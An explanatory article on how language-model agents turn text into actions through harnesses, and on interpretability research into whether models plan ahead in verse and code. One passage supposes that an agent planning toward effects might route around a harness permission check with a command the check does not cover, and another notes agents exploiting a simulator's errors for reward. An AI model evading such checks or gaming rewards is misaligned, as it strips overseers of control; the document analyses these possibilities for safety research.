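# Language models whose outputs are carried out: planning toward text, planning toward effects, and the safety arguments that relied on the difference

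## How a language model's output becomes an action

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most people know these models as chat assistants, whose answers a person reads and then uses or ignores. Developers also connect them to software that carries out what they write, so that a line of output can delete a file, send an email or place an order. A model connected this way is usually called an agent. The connection matters for AI safety because several well-known arguments about language models, some of them reassuring, assume that the model only predicts text. Judging those arguments requires knowing where prediction stops and action starts, which depends on fairly ordinary software.

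### Predicting and sampling text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The network works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, and other tokens smaller values. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. If the program picks "all", the network's next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77, and the program picks again. The text so far is the context, and the tokens the model adds are the continuation. Each new token joins the context for the next one, so the model conditions on its own earlier output in the same way as on the words a person typed.

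The rule for picking a token belongs to the surrounding program, and it makes a large difference. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, shows three rules at work on the words "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token and ends up with "the capital of France". Pure sampling draws from the whole distribution, unlikely tokens included, and can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling draws only from the likeliest tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, say 90 percent, and yields a sensible but less predictable sentence about architecture. A further setting, the temperature T, reshapes the distribution before the draw. If z(w) is the network's raw score for token w, then

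P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T), summed over all tokens v.

Raising the sampling temperature T spreads probability from the top-scoring tokens to the others. An agent given the same context can therefore issue different commands in different runs.

Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in stages. In pretraining, the network goes through a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable next time.

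Instruction tuning keeps this objective but applies it to a collection of instructions and responses. The model learns to predict the responses, and afterwards it tends to answer questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training is called outcome training when the reward depends on the effects of executing the model's outputs.

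### One tool call, step by step

The harness is the software that links a model to the world. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools and "produces effects outside the model itself". According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), some engineers reserve "harness" for the loop that calls the model and runs its commands, and call the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffold, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more convenient for discussing effects, meaning changes outside the model's context.

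The harness first writes a description of each available tool into the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the description that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses for its tool for running shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. It has a name, a one-line explanation ("Runs a shell command and returns its output") and a list of arguments: the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model receives this description but not the code that runs the tool.

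The person's request comes next, and the model generates either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured output naming a function and its arguments. In the format OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, the model writes a tool call as a header addressed to the function, then the arguments in JSON (a standard notation for structured data), and then a special marker signaling that a tool should run. A different marker ends a finished answer. The harness stops generation when the model produces either marker.

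The harness then parses the call, which contains an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. Execution means that the harness uses these to look up the matching piece of ordinary code and runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* similarly describes actions as "suggested by the model". The harness can also block or delay a suggested action. Codex, for example, has settings for when a shell command needs the user's permission and for which folders it may write to.

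Some calls fail. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated office, shopping and finance software, distinguishes valid calls from two kinds that fail. Malformed calls name a tool that doesn't exist or break the argument format. Other calls are well formed but fail when they run, for instance because they refer to a user who doesn't exist.

Whatever the result, the harness converts it to text, appends it to the context under a header with the tool's name, opens a new message for the model to fill, and runs the network again. The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

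Suppose somebody asks an agent to rename a file. The table shows the whole context in simplified form, with a shell tool like the one in Codex. The network reads all eight pieces as a single string.

| Piece | Text in the context | Origin of the tokens | File on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool `shell`: runs a shell command and returns its output; arguments `command`, `workdir` | Harness | `draft.txt` |
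| 2 | Rename draft.txt to report.txt. | Person | `draft.txt` |
| 3 | The `mv` command will do this. `shell {"command": ["mv", "draft.txt", "report.txt"], "workdir": "/notes"}` | **Model** | `draft.txt` |
| 4 | A marker that ends the message and signals a tool call | **Model** | `draft.txt` |
| 5 | Exit code 0, no output | Environment, through the harness | `report.txt` |
| 6 | No error. List the folder to check. `shell {"command": ["ls"], "workdir": "/notes"}`, and the same marker | **Model** | `report.txt` |
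| 7 | `report.txt` | Environment, through the harness | `report.txt` |
| 8 | The file is now called report.txt. | **Model** | `report.txt` |

The disk changes between pieces 4 and 5, while the model is writing nothing. The marker in piece 4 is important because the harness stops sampling there and runs the command, so piece 5 is the command's actual output. The network produces a probability distribution after any context, including one that ends in a tool call. If the harness ignored the marker and kept sampling, the model could write a plausible result itself, and piece 5 would be a prediction of what the command returns.

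In longer tasks, the model's share of the context can be very small. Li and colleagues gave their agents descriptions of more than 300 tools and counted an average of 29,964 tokens of prompt, 1,750 tokens of tool results and 901 tokens written by the model, so the model wrote less than 3 percent of the total. The tool descriptions make this an extreme case, but even without the prompt, the tool results are about twice as long as the model's writing.

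### The same string, inert or executed

`mv draft.txt report.txt` in a chat window is a line of text, and the disk stays as it was. The same characters in a harness rename a file. The network may well have done exactly the same computation in both cases. A developer could take the harness from the table and swap its shell for a stub that records commands without running them, and the context up to piece 4, the probabilities and the sampled tokens could all be identical. Whether an effect follows is a fact about the software on the other side of the marker. (A chat window is not perfectly inert either, since a person can copy the command into a terminal and so do the harness's job by hand.)

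Li and colleagues use a notation that makes the separation exact. They treat a tool as a function

t : S × A → S × O,

which takes the current state of the environment S and the arguments A, and gives back a new state and an observation O. Only the observation goes into the context. The new state stays outside, and the model can learn about it only through further observations. Their scoring follows the same line: they count a run as correct only if every required change to the state is there and nothing else has changed, so a confident closing message earns nothing.

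A tool call can return an observation without having an effect, or have an effect while returning almost no observation. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog post that constructs a working agent in under 350 lines of code, includes an observation without an effect. The author gave a small model, Mistral Small, a thermometer tool that always returns 25 and a heating tool that returns the sentence "The heat is now on". Neither tool is connected to a device. When asked to turn on the heat if the room was below 40 degrees, the model called both tools and said it had turned on the heat. When the author changed the heating tool to return an empty string, the model made the same calls but told the user that it had no access to external tools. Only the returned text differed between the two versions. This was a weak model, and the author warns that the behaviour varies from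 run to run, so the episode is poor evidence about current agents. The dependence on returned text is general, though. Piece 5 of the table has an effect with almost no observation, since `mv` prints nothing when it works, which is why the table includes piece 6.

### Looking inside the model

The model and the environment exchange only text. But much of the network's computation never appears as text, and whether a model plans ahead is a question about that computation.

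The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers. Each layer transforms the vectors and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states. A feature is a property that they represent, such as the passage being in French or a bracket still being open. Many researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that high-level features correspond to approximately linear directions in the space of these vectors (Wikipedia, *Mechanistic interpretability*). If so, one can measure a feature by checking how far a hidden state extends along that feature's direction.

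Hidden states can also remain available after a tool call, even though the network keeps no memory between runs and the harness has to resend the conversation each time. Bolin points out that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the system reuse earlier computation. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden states at a given position depend only on the text up to that position. The hidden states behind the `mv` command are therefore the same before and after the result arrives, and later positions can still draw on them, as long as the harness doesn't change the earlier text. Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length, and OpenAI advises developers who use the gpt-oss models to drop earlier reasoning after a final answer but keep it while the model is making tool calls.

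The simplest tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier. Researchers run the model on many texts with a known property, record the hidden states, train the classifier to predict the property from them, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. The lecture slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) give the example of what a model encodes about its user. For an agent, researchers could train a probe to detect whether the last command succeeded.

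A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. For example, a toy network's hidden state might consist of two numbers, a and b, both equal to 1 when `draft.txt` exists and 0 when it is missing. The next layer writes the rename command if a is 1 and an apology if a is 0, and it multiplies b by zero. A probe trained on b alone can be used to predict with perfect accuracy whether the file exists, yet b has no effect on what the network writes. Real hidden states contain far more numbers, and some of the information a probe can find in them may also be an unused by-product.

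Activation patching tests whether part of a model's hidden state influences its output. A researcher runs the model on two contexts, one where the file exists and one where it is missing, and saves the hidden states from the first run. She then repeats the second run, but at a chosen point overwrites part of the hidden state with the saved values. If the model now writes the rename command instead of an apology, the overwritten part helps to cause the output. In the toy network, patching a flips the result and patching b does nothing. Imperial College London (2026), in slides from a seminar on explainable AI, classifies probes as methods that observe correlations and patching as a method that intervenes. Another lecture, *Interpretability*, describes probes as showing what a model "knows" and patching as showing how it computes, though "knows" is too strong for a value like b, which has no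 effect on the result.

Patching can also mislead researchers, especially when it has no effect. If two parts of the network carry the same information and either would be enough, overwriting one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

Researchers have used these tools to look for latent planning in ordinary text generation, meaning an internal representation of a later output that helps cause that output and shapes what the model writes before it. In an agent, the later output may be a command, and before issuing it the model may receive several results that it did not write and could at best guess. Does planning learned on text carry over to that setting? Which safety arguments that assume the model only predicts text still hold once a harness executes the text?

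## Three things the distinction between text and world can mean

Someone who calls a language model "only a text predictor" could mean that nothing runs what it writes, that its training rewarded it for matching text, or that any planning inside it is about words rather than the things the words describe. Connecting the model to a harness affects these claims differently.

Whether software carries out a model's output depends on how the model is deployed. Executing the output removes this difference between text and world immediately, with no change to the model's weights. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states that "An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text". This isn't very reassuring, because it is as true of a model whose commands are deleting files as of a model in a chat window.

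The distinction can refer to what the training objective scores. Pretraining and instruction tuning score how closely the output matches a text, while outcome training scores what happens after the output is executed. The developer chooses the objective, which doesn't have to match how the model is deployed. A model trained only on text can be put in a harness that runs its commands, and a model trained on whether its code passes tests can be put in a chat window where nothing runs. Training on people's preferences is harder to classify because the rater judges a text, but the score depends on one of the text's effects, the rater's approval.

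Whether an internal plan concerns a string or a state of affairs is a fact about the model. When a user asks for `draft.txt` to become `report.txt`, a plan over strings would be a representation of the upcoming characters `mv draft.txt report.txt`. A plan over effects would be a representation of a disk that holds the file under its new name, from which the model works out what to write. (A plan to end with the sentence "The file is now called report.txt" would still be a plan over a string, even though the sentence is about the disk.)

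A model's deployment and training objective are not enough to determine which kind of plan it has, so finding out requires experiments. Predicting text about files may require keeping track of the files, so training on text could produce representations of states. Training on outcomes could just raise the probability of strings that happened to work. A model might also have both kinds of plan, or different kinds for different tasks.

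Discussions of how language models could become goal-directed often mix these facts. A forum answer, *Or what should I read to understand this?*, lists reinforcement learning alongside an "outer loop", software that has a model predict the consequences of many actions and then picks among them. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, whereas the loop changes only the deployment, and the model inside it might only predict.

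### Hard cases

The deployment question looks like the easy one, since either something runs the output or nothing does. Some cases are less clear.

| Output | What acts on it | What changes outside the context | What the model reads back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive message | A reader | The reader's opinions and later actions | The reader's reply |
| Code printed in a chat | Nothing, unless somebody runs it | Nothing | Nothing |
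| Command in a sandbox | Real software, closed off from other systems | Files inside the sandbox | The command's actual output |
| Tool call answered by a second model | The second model | At most, a record of an imagined environment | A predicted output |

Even text that is only read can affect the world by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants exchanged messages with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. In another, AI systems shifted political opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at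 least the semifinals of major international competitions.

Money moved as a result of these conversations even though they involved no harness. But readers are less reliable than a harness, because they can disagree, lose interest or forget. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A shell, by contrast, runs any valid command it is given. So execution makes the effects of persuasive text faster and more dependable, but the text can have effects without it.

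The donations also don't show what kind of plan the model had. The researchers had instructed it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. In the experiments on opinions, persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. A model that writes long, fact-filled replies because it was instructed to could have much of this effect without representing the reader's state of mind.

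Printed code that is never run is the opposite case, because it describes effects but has none. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave models unfinished Python functions preceded by a line such as `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of the built-in functions for measuring length and displaying text. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a corrected version. Across 1,000 functions, every model scored this way assigned higher probability to the wrong code. The researchers never ran the code, which was wrong only because of what it would have done. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

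Printed code can also take effect later. If an agent saves a script to a file and a scheduler runs it overnight, nobody looking at the model's output that afternoon could have been certain whether it would have an effect.

A sandbox is an environment that developers isolate from other systems to contain mistakes. Commands in a sandbox do run, and a file deleted there is gone, so calls made in a sandbox count as executed. The isolation only limits how far their effects reach. The model may have no way to detect the isolation, and models have misjudged whether a system was real.

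The hardest case is a tool call answered by a second model imitating the tool. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such simulators from recordings of agents at work, for use when the original system is unavailable. In one example, an agent deletes `report.txt`. A real shell may print nothing, but a later command to read the file must return an error. A model that predicts each response from the transcript can lose track of such a silent change, so the paper's system, Trace2Env, keeps a separate record of the simulated state. The second model proposes a response and a change to the record, and ordinary software checks the proposal before accepting it.

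There is no file in Trace2Env, but the agent's command changes a state outside the agent's context. The call is probably best described as affecting the simulator but not any disk. In principle, the agent's context could match, token for token, what a real shell would have produced. If so, the model's internals would be the same in both cases, so no experiment on the model alone could tell them apart.

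Such a simulator also complicates the objective. If a developer trains an agent on its success in the simulator, the reward depends on the consequences that the second model predicts. Commands that exploit that model's mistakes could score well and then fail on a real computer. Long and colleagues check for mismatches by replaying an agent's actions in the real environment. Actions chosen inside Trace2Env stayed valid there more often than actions chosen inside simpler simulators.

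### The swap test

A model's plan is difficult to study because a given string normally has the same effect. `mv` renames files, so a plan to write `mv` and a plan to rename a file lead to the same behaviour. The swap test separates the string from its usual effect so that the two plans can be distinguished.

One half of the test keeps a command's wording and changes what it does. Suppose the tool description states that in this shell `mv` deletes files and `rm` renames them. The user again asks for `draft.txt` to become `report.txt`. A planner over strings would aim for `mv draft.txt report.txt`, because that command usually follows such a request, and would delete the draft. A planner over effects would start from the file under its new name and work back to `rm draft.txt report.txt`, which looks dangerous but correctly renames the file here.

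The other half keeps the effect and changes the command. `mv` no longer exists, and an invented command, `zq`, renames files instead. A planner over effects still aims to rename the file, so it writes `zq draft.txt report.txt`, while a planner over strings still writes `mv` and gets an error.

Researchers have built similar swaps for programming languages. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses two altered versions of a small language. One exchanges the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". The other keeps the usual operations but gives them unfamiliar symbols. The model receives the language's rules and a program, and has to predict whether the program runs or which rule it breaks. An earlier paper, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), also exchanged symbols' meanings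 and found that performance "deteriorates sharply" even though the prompt supplied the new rules. Both papers test predictions about programs, so they bear only indirectly on how models plan actions.

Agents can fail on wording and on effects separately. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) distinguishes agents that get an environment's format wrong from agents that get its behaviour wrong, and uses a different remedy for each. The first remedy adjusts the model's output distribution to fit the format. The second has the agent explore beforehand to learn how the environment behaves.

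Passing the swap test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could pass without any representation of the disk. The description has "renames" next to `rm`, and the user's request has "rename", so a model can get the right answer by matching the two words and copying the command beside the match.

A harder version changes the environment and leaves the description alone, so that the model has to discover the change. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, come close to this. They start from tasks that an agent has already solved in a terminal, find an assumption behind the solution, and break it. If the agent saved its work in a certain folder, for example, the folder might now refuse new files. The instruction and the automatic grader stay the same, and the researchers keep only tasks where the old reference solution fails and an adapted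 one succeeds. With I for the instruction, E for the environment and G for the grader, they compare three versions:

- ordinary: (I, E, G)
- changed without notice: (I, E′, G)
- changed with notice: (I′, E′, G), where I′ states the change but gives no advice about it.

On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 percent in the ordinary version to 53.4 percent in the version with an unannounced change. Telling the models about the change recovered 71.7 percent of the loss on average. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what had changed, which models do not have to do in a test with a full description. The models differed a great deal. GPT-5.5 fell only from 97.0 to 74.5 percent. It noticed the change about as often as Grok-4.20, in roughly 80 percent of runs, but it revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of runs, against 47.1 percent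 for Grok-4.20.

Even this version doesn't settle whether a model plans toward text or toward effects. Success is ambiguous because the model learns of the change through error messages, which are text, and its training data probably contain many examples of an error followed by the usual fix. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that plans toward effects would still write `mv` if it hadn't yet learned that `mv` deletes files.

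Activation patching could help show whether a model's hidden state holds the string it is about to write or the effect it intends. Suppose a researcher runs the model in an ordinary shell where the user asks to rename a file, and saves part of the hidden state just before the model writes the command. She then patches it into a run where `zq` is the command for renaming and the user has asked for a copy of the file. If the saved part holds a string, the model should write `mv`. If it holds an intended effect, the model should write `zq`, which appeared nowhere in the first run. The model might still write `zq` if the saved part holds only the verb "rename", so she would also need to test requests that describe the same final state in other words.

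### Acting differently if the consequences were different

The swap test resembles a formal definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change shape for a wider pipe.

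Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and, because of ice, ends up where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If p falls to 0.25, choosing right yields 0.3 and choosing left yields 0.7. A mouse that knows about the change and switches to left meets the definition. The mouse must know about the change because no system can adapt to a change it cannot detect.

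Whether a language model counts as an agent depends on whether the system under study includes training. Suppose that `mv` started deleting files, but only on the machines that a model's commands reach. Pretraining would use the same text and produce the same weights, so it doesn't adapt to what the model's outputs do (though self-fulfilling predictions complicate this). Outcome training would give `mv` a low reward on renaming tasks and make it less probable. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Similarly, a thermostat can't adapt to a heater that starts cooling the room, but its designers can.

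This definition is hard to apply to a frozen language model, because the model's behaviour can still change with its context. The model never adapts if "policy" means the fixed mapping from contexts to outputs, but if "policy" means its behaviour in a particular shell, it can adapt when someone explains that the shell has changed. Kenton and colleagues allow people to learn of a change through ordinary language, and by the same standard a model that reads a tool description and switches to `rm` is an agent. The word-matching model would then be an agent too, because the definition concerns behaviour under changed conditions and does not depend on what a plan represents.

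How well a frozen model adapts also depends on its training. Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Training on ordinary terminal tasks raised its success on ordinary tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but its success on tasks with unannounced changes rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent. When half of the training tasks had changed environments, success on new changes rose to between 27.6 and 29.5 percent. Another method, ECHO, reached 26.3 percent after training on ordinary tasks alone, though a gap of 42 points remained between ordinary and changed tasks. So outcome training can improve a model's use of methods that usually work much more than its ability to notice when they have stopped working.

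Kenton and colleagues also offer a way to find out which effects a system pursues for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. Similarly, suppose a user asks an agent to rename a file to `report.txt` because a backup program copies only files with that name. A researcher could state in the agent's context that the program now copies every file, and make renaming difficult. If the agent stops trying to rename the file, the name was a means to the backup. If it keeps trying, it may value the name itself or may just be following the literal request.

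The difference between the two kinds of plan matters for safety partly because it affects how a model responds to the controls in its harness. Kenton and colleagues analyse a decision-maker whose choices a human can override, and point out that it will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the overrides. A permission check on shell commands is an override of this kind. A planner over strings would respond to the check only if the text it learned from contained that response, whereas a planner over effects has a reason to take the check into account whenever it could stop a command from producing the intended result. The planner over effects might ask the user for permission, or it might find a command that the check doesn't cover.

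## Planning ahead in text generation

A probe can often find a later word in a model's hidden states, but that isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two causal conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model's internal representation of a token or concept causes the model to output it at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the planned one.

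Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, whereas backward planning requires the later word to affect the earlier ones.

### From "accountant" to "an"

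Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the smallest case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". A model that chose each word without regard to later ones would tend to write "a", which is far more common.

Researchers tested whether Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, would choose "a" or "an" to fit the coming word, using five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and the 4- and 8-billion models fell in between. Failure to work out the coming word doesn't explain the errors. In a similar task about dogs, with a choice between "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters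 could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

To see how the large model succeeds, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as features that a person can label. They then traced which features activate which others. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of the job activates features for "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". The model then writes "an", followed by "accountant" on the next pass.

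The researchers tested this account by changing the models' features. Setting the "accountant" features to zero lowered the probability of "an" when a model had originally chosen the right article. Multiplying those features by five raised it sharply when a model had chosen the wrong one, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference when the right article was "a", presumably because a model doesn't need to plan ahead to write its default article.

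The "accountant" features promote "an" at least partly through intermediate features, not just directly by resembling the output direction for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions, the effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. For articles, it is hard to rule out that the model has stored a single phrase such as "an accountant". That explanation is much less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where the model has to do a subtraction to know which verb it needs.

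The interventions also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These seem to have the same mechanism as the largest one, but when they fail, far fewer of the planning features are active.

### Why a next-token predictor would prepare for later tokens

Pretraining scores each prediction on the next token, so it isn't obvious why a network would represent anything further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes features it doesn't need for the current token because they will help with a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to help later as well. If the breadcrumbs hypothesis is right, probes could predict future tokens from the network's activations even though it computes nothing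 specifically for those tokens.

Pre-caching is possible because later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j, then training follows the gradient

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all j ≥ i.

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to reduce errors at later positions, so they reward preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse those models performed.

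The difference between ordinarily trained and myopic networks was large on a task designed to require preparation. The network read a series of random numbers and at unpredictable moments had to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the last ten. An ordinarily trained network computed and stored each sine as the number arrived, and its error stayed below 0.1. Myopic networks had errors of about 1 or more, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

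In English text the difference was very small. Myopic training raised the prediction error of a model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't read earlier hidden states scored 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided nearly all the benefit of looking back. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but the largest that Wu and colleagues tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

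More recent work suggests that models face a tradeoff when they prepare for later tokens beyond what already helps them predict the next one. *LightMTP* (2026) covers methods that train a network to predict several tokens at once. These methods put more information about future tokens into the hidden states, but at the scale tested, further gains eventually make the network worse at predicting the next token.

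The breadcrumbs hypothesis is a serious objection to studies that use probes alone. It doesn't undermine the result on articles, though, because it explains where a representation comes from without settling what the representation does. Representing "accountant" immediately helps the model choose "an", so the feature for "accountant" could be a breadcrumb and still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Planning one word ahead can be a by-product of predicting the next token well. Planning a whole line ahead is harder to explain this way, since knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" helps little in choosing its first word.

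### Rhyming couplets

The best-known evidence for longer plans comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than looking for one only at the last word.

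These features met both conditions. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading there. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", through features for comparisons, so the model was in effect building a simile that could end with "rabbit". The researchers could also change the ending by suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green", but only if they did this at the line break.

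They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. Some of the lines lead up to the word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Others hardly do, such as the continuation of a poem about a bot named Claude, "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" makes it fit.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and do not claim that the mechanisms are typical. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

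Open models show much less planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. It typically began the second line with little planning. Partway through, features marking an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and injecting those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

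The test for backward planning was more demanding. If a model had shaped its line around the new rhyme, that line should make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line does. Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from both lines and had the model finish each one while steering it toward the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. When the model finished the line it had written under steering without being steered again, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The words before the rhyme had changed, but they didn't particularly suit the new ending.

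There were hints of more local planning. In a few couplets, the 14-billion model had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", shortly before writing "in the night". When the researchers injected features like this into simple prose stories, the larger models more often produced whole phrases that fit the word. But few outputs did so, and the effect depended heavily on the injection strength.

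*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with activation patching across the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes predicted the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, and did so better in larger models. The probe results alone would suggest that planning is widespread.

Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at that last word or at the line break, and counted how often the completion rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright", or the equivalent for other pairs. One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the results of patching all layers at once.

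| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The results in the middle column could come from improvisation alone, since any model that rhymes has to use the word it is rhyming with. Only Gemma-3-27B also uses information stored at the line break. Patching layer 33 alone at that position switched the rhyme in 63 percent of completions. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy information between positions. Transferring the rhyme through those heads alone switched it in 57 percent of completions.

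The failed patches could be misleading, because the rhyme word itself is a second copy of the information. But in the Qwen and Llama models, patching the rhyme word redirected the ending even at layers where the line break already carried the old rhyme, so the copy at the line break probably has little influence. The experiment is also limited to five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so even the result for Gemma-3-27B is about forward planning alone. The stored information could be a sound to match rather than a particular word.

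Size alone can't explain the pattern, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model that plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a later stress test on smaller open models, also found no plan at the line break across 444 prompt pairs and 8,640 generated lines. Interventions there could almost determine the next token, but their effect faded within the line and didn't change the rhyme. The same interventions changed the rhyme when applied just before the model wrote it. The paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested, so the two results don't conflict.

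### Code written as text

One might expect more planning in code than in verse, because programs have rigid structure and an early choice can commit a programmer to a particular ending. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters. Their criteria resemble Hanna and Ameisen's. A feature counts as part of a plan if it promotes a later token, and if suppressing it early removes that token and also changes the next token and something between the two. If the feature has an effect only just before the token appears, the model counts as improvising.

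The small model improvised its line in the couplet about the carrot, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had no influence until the last word.

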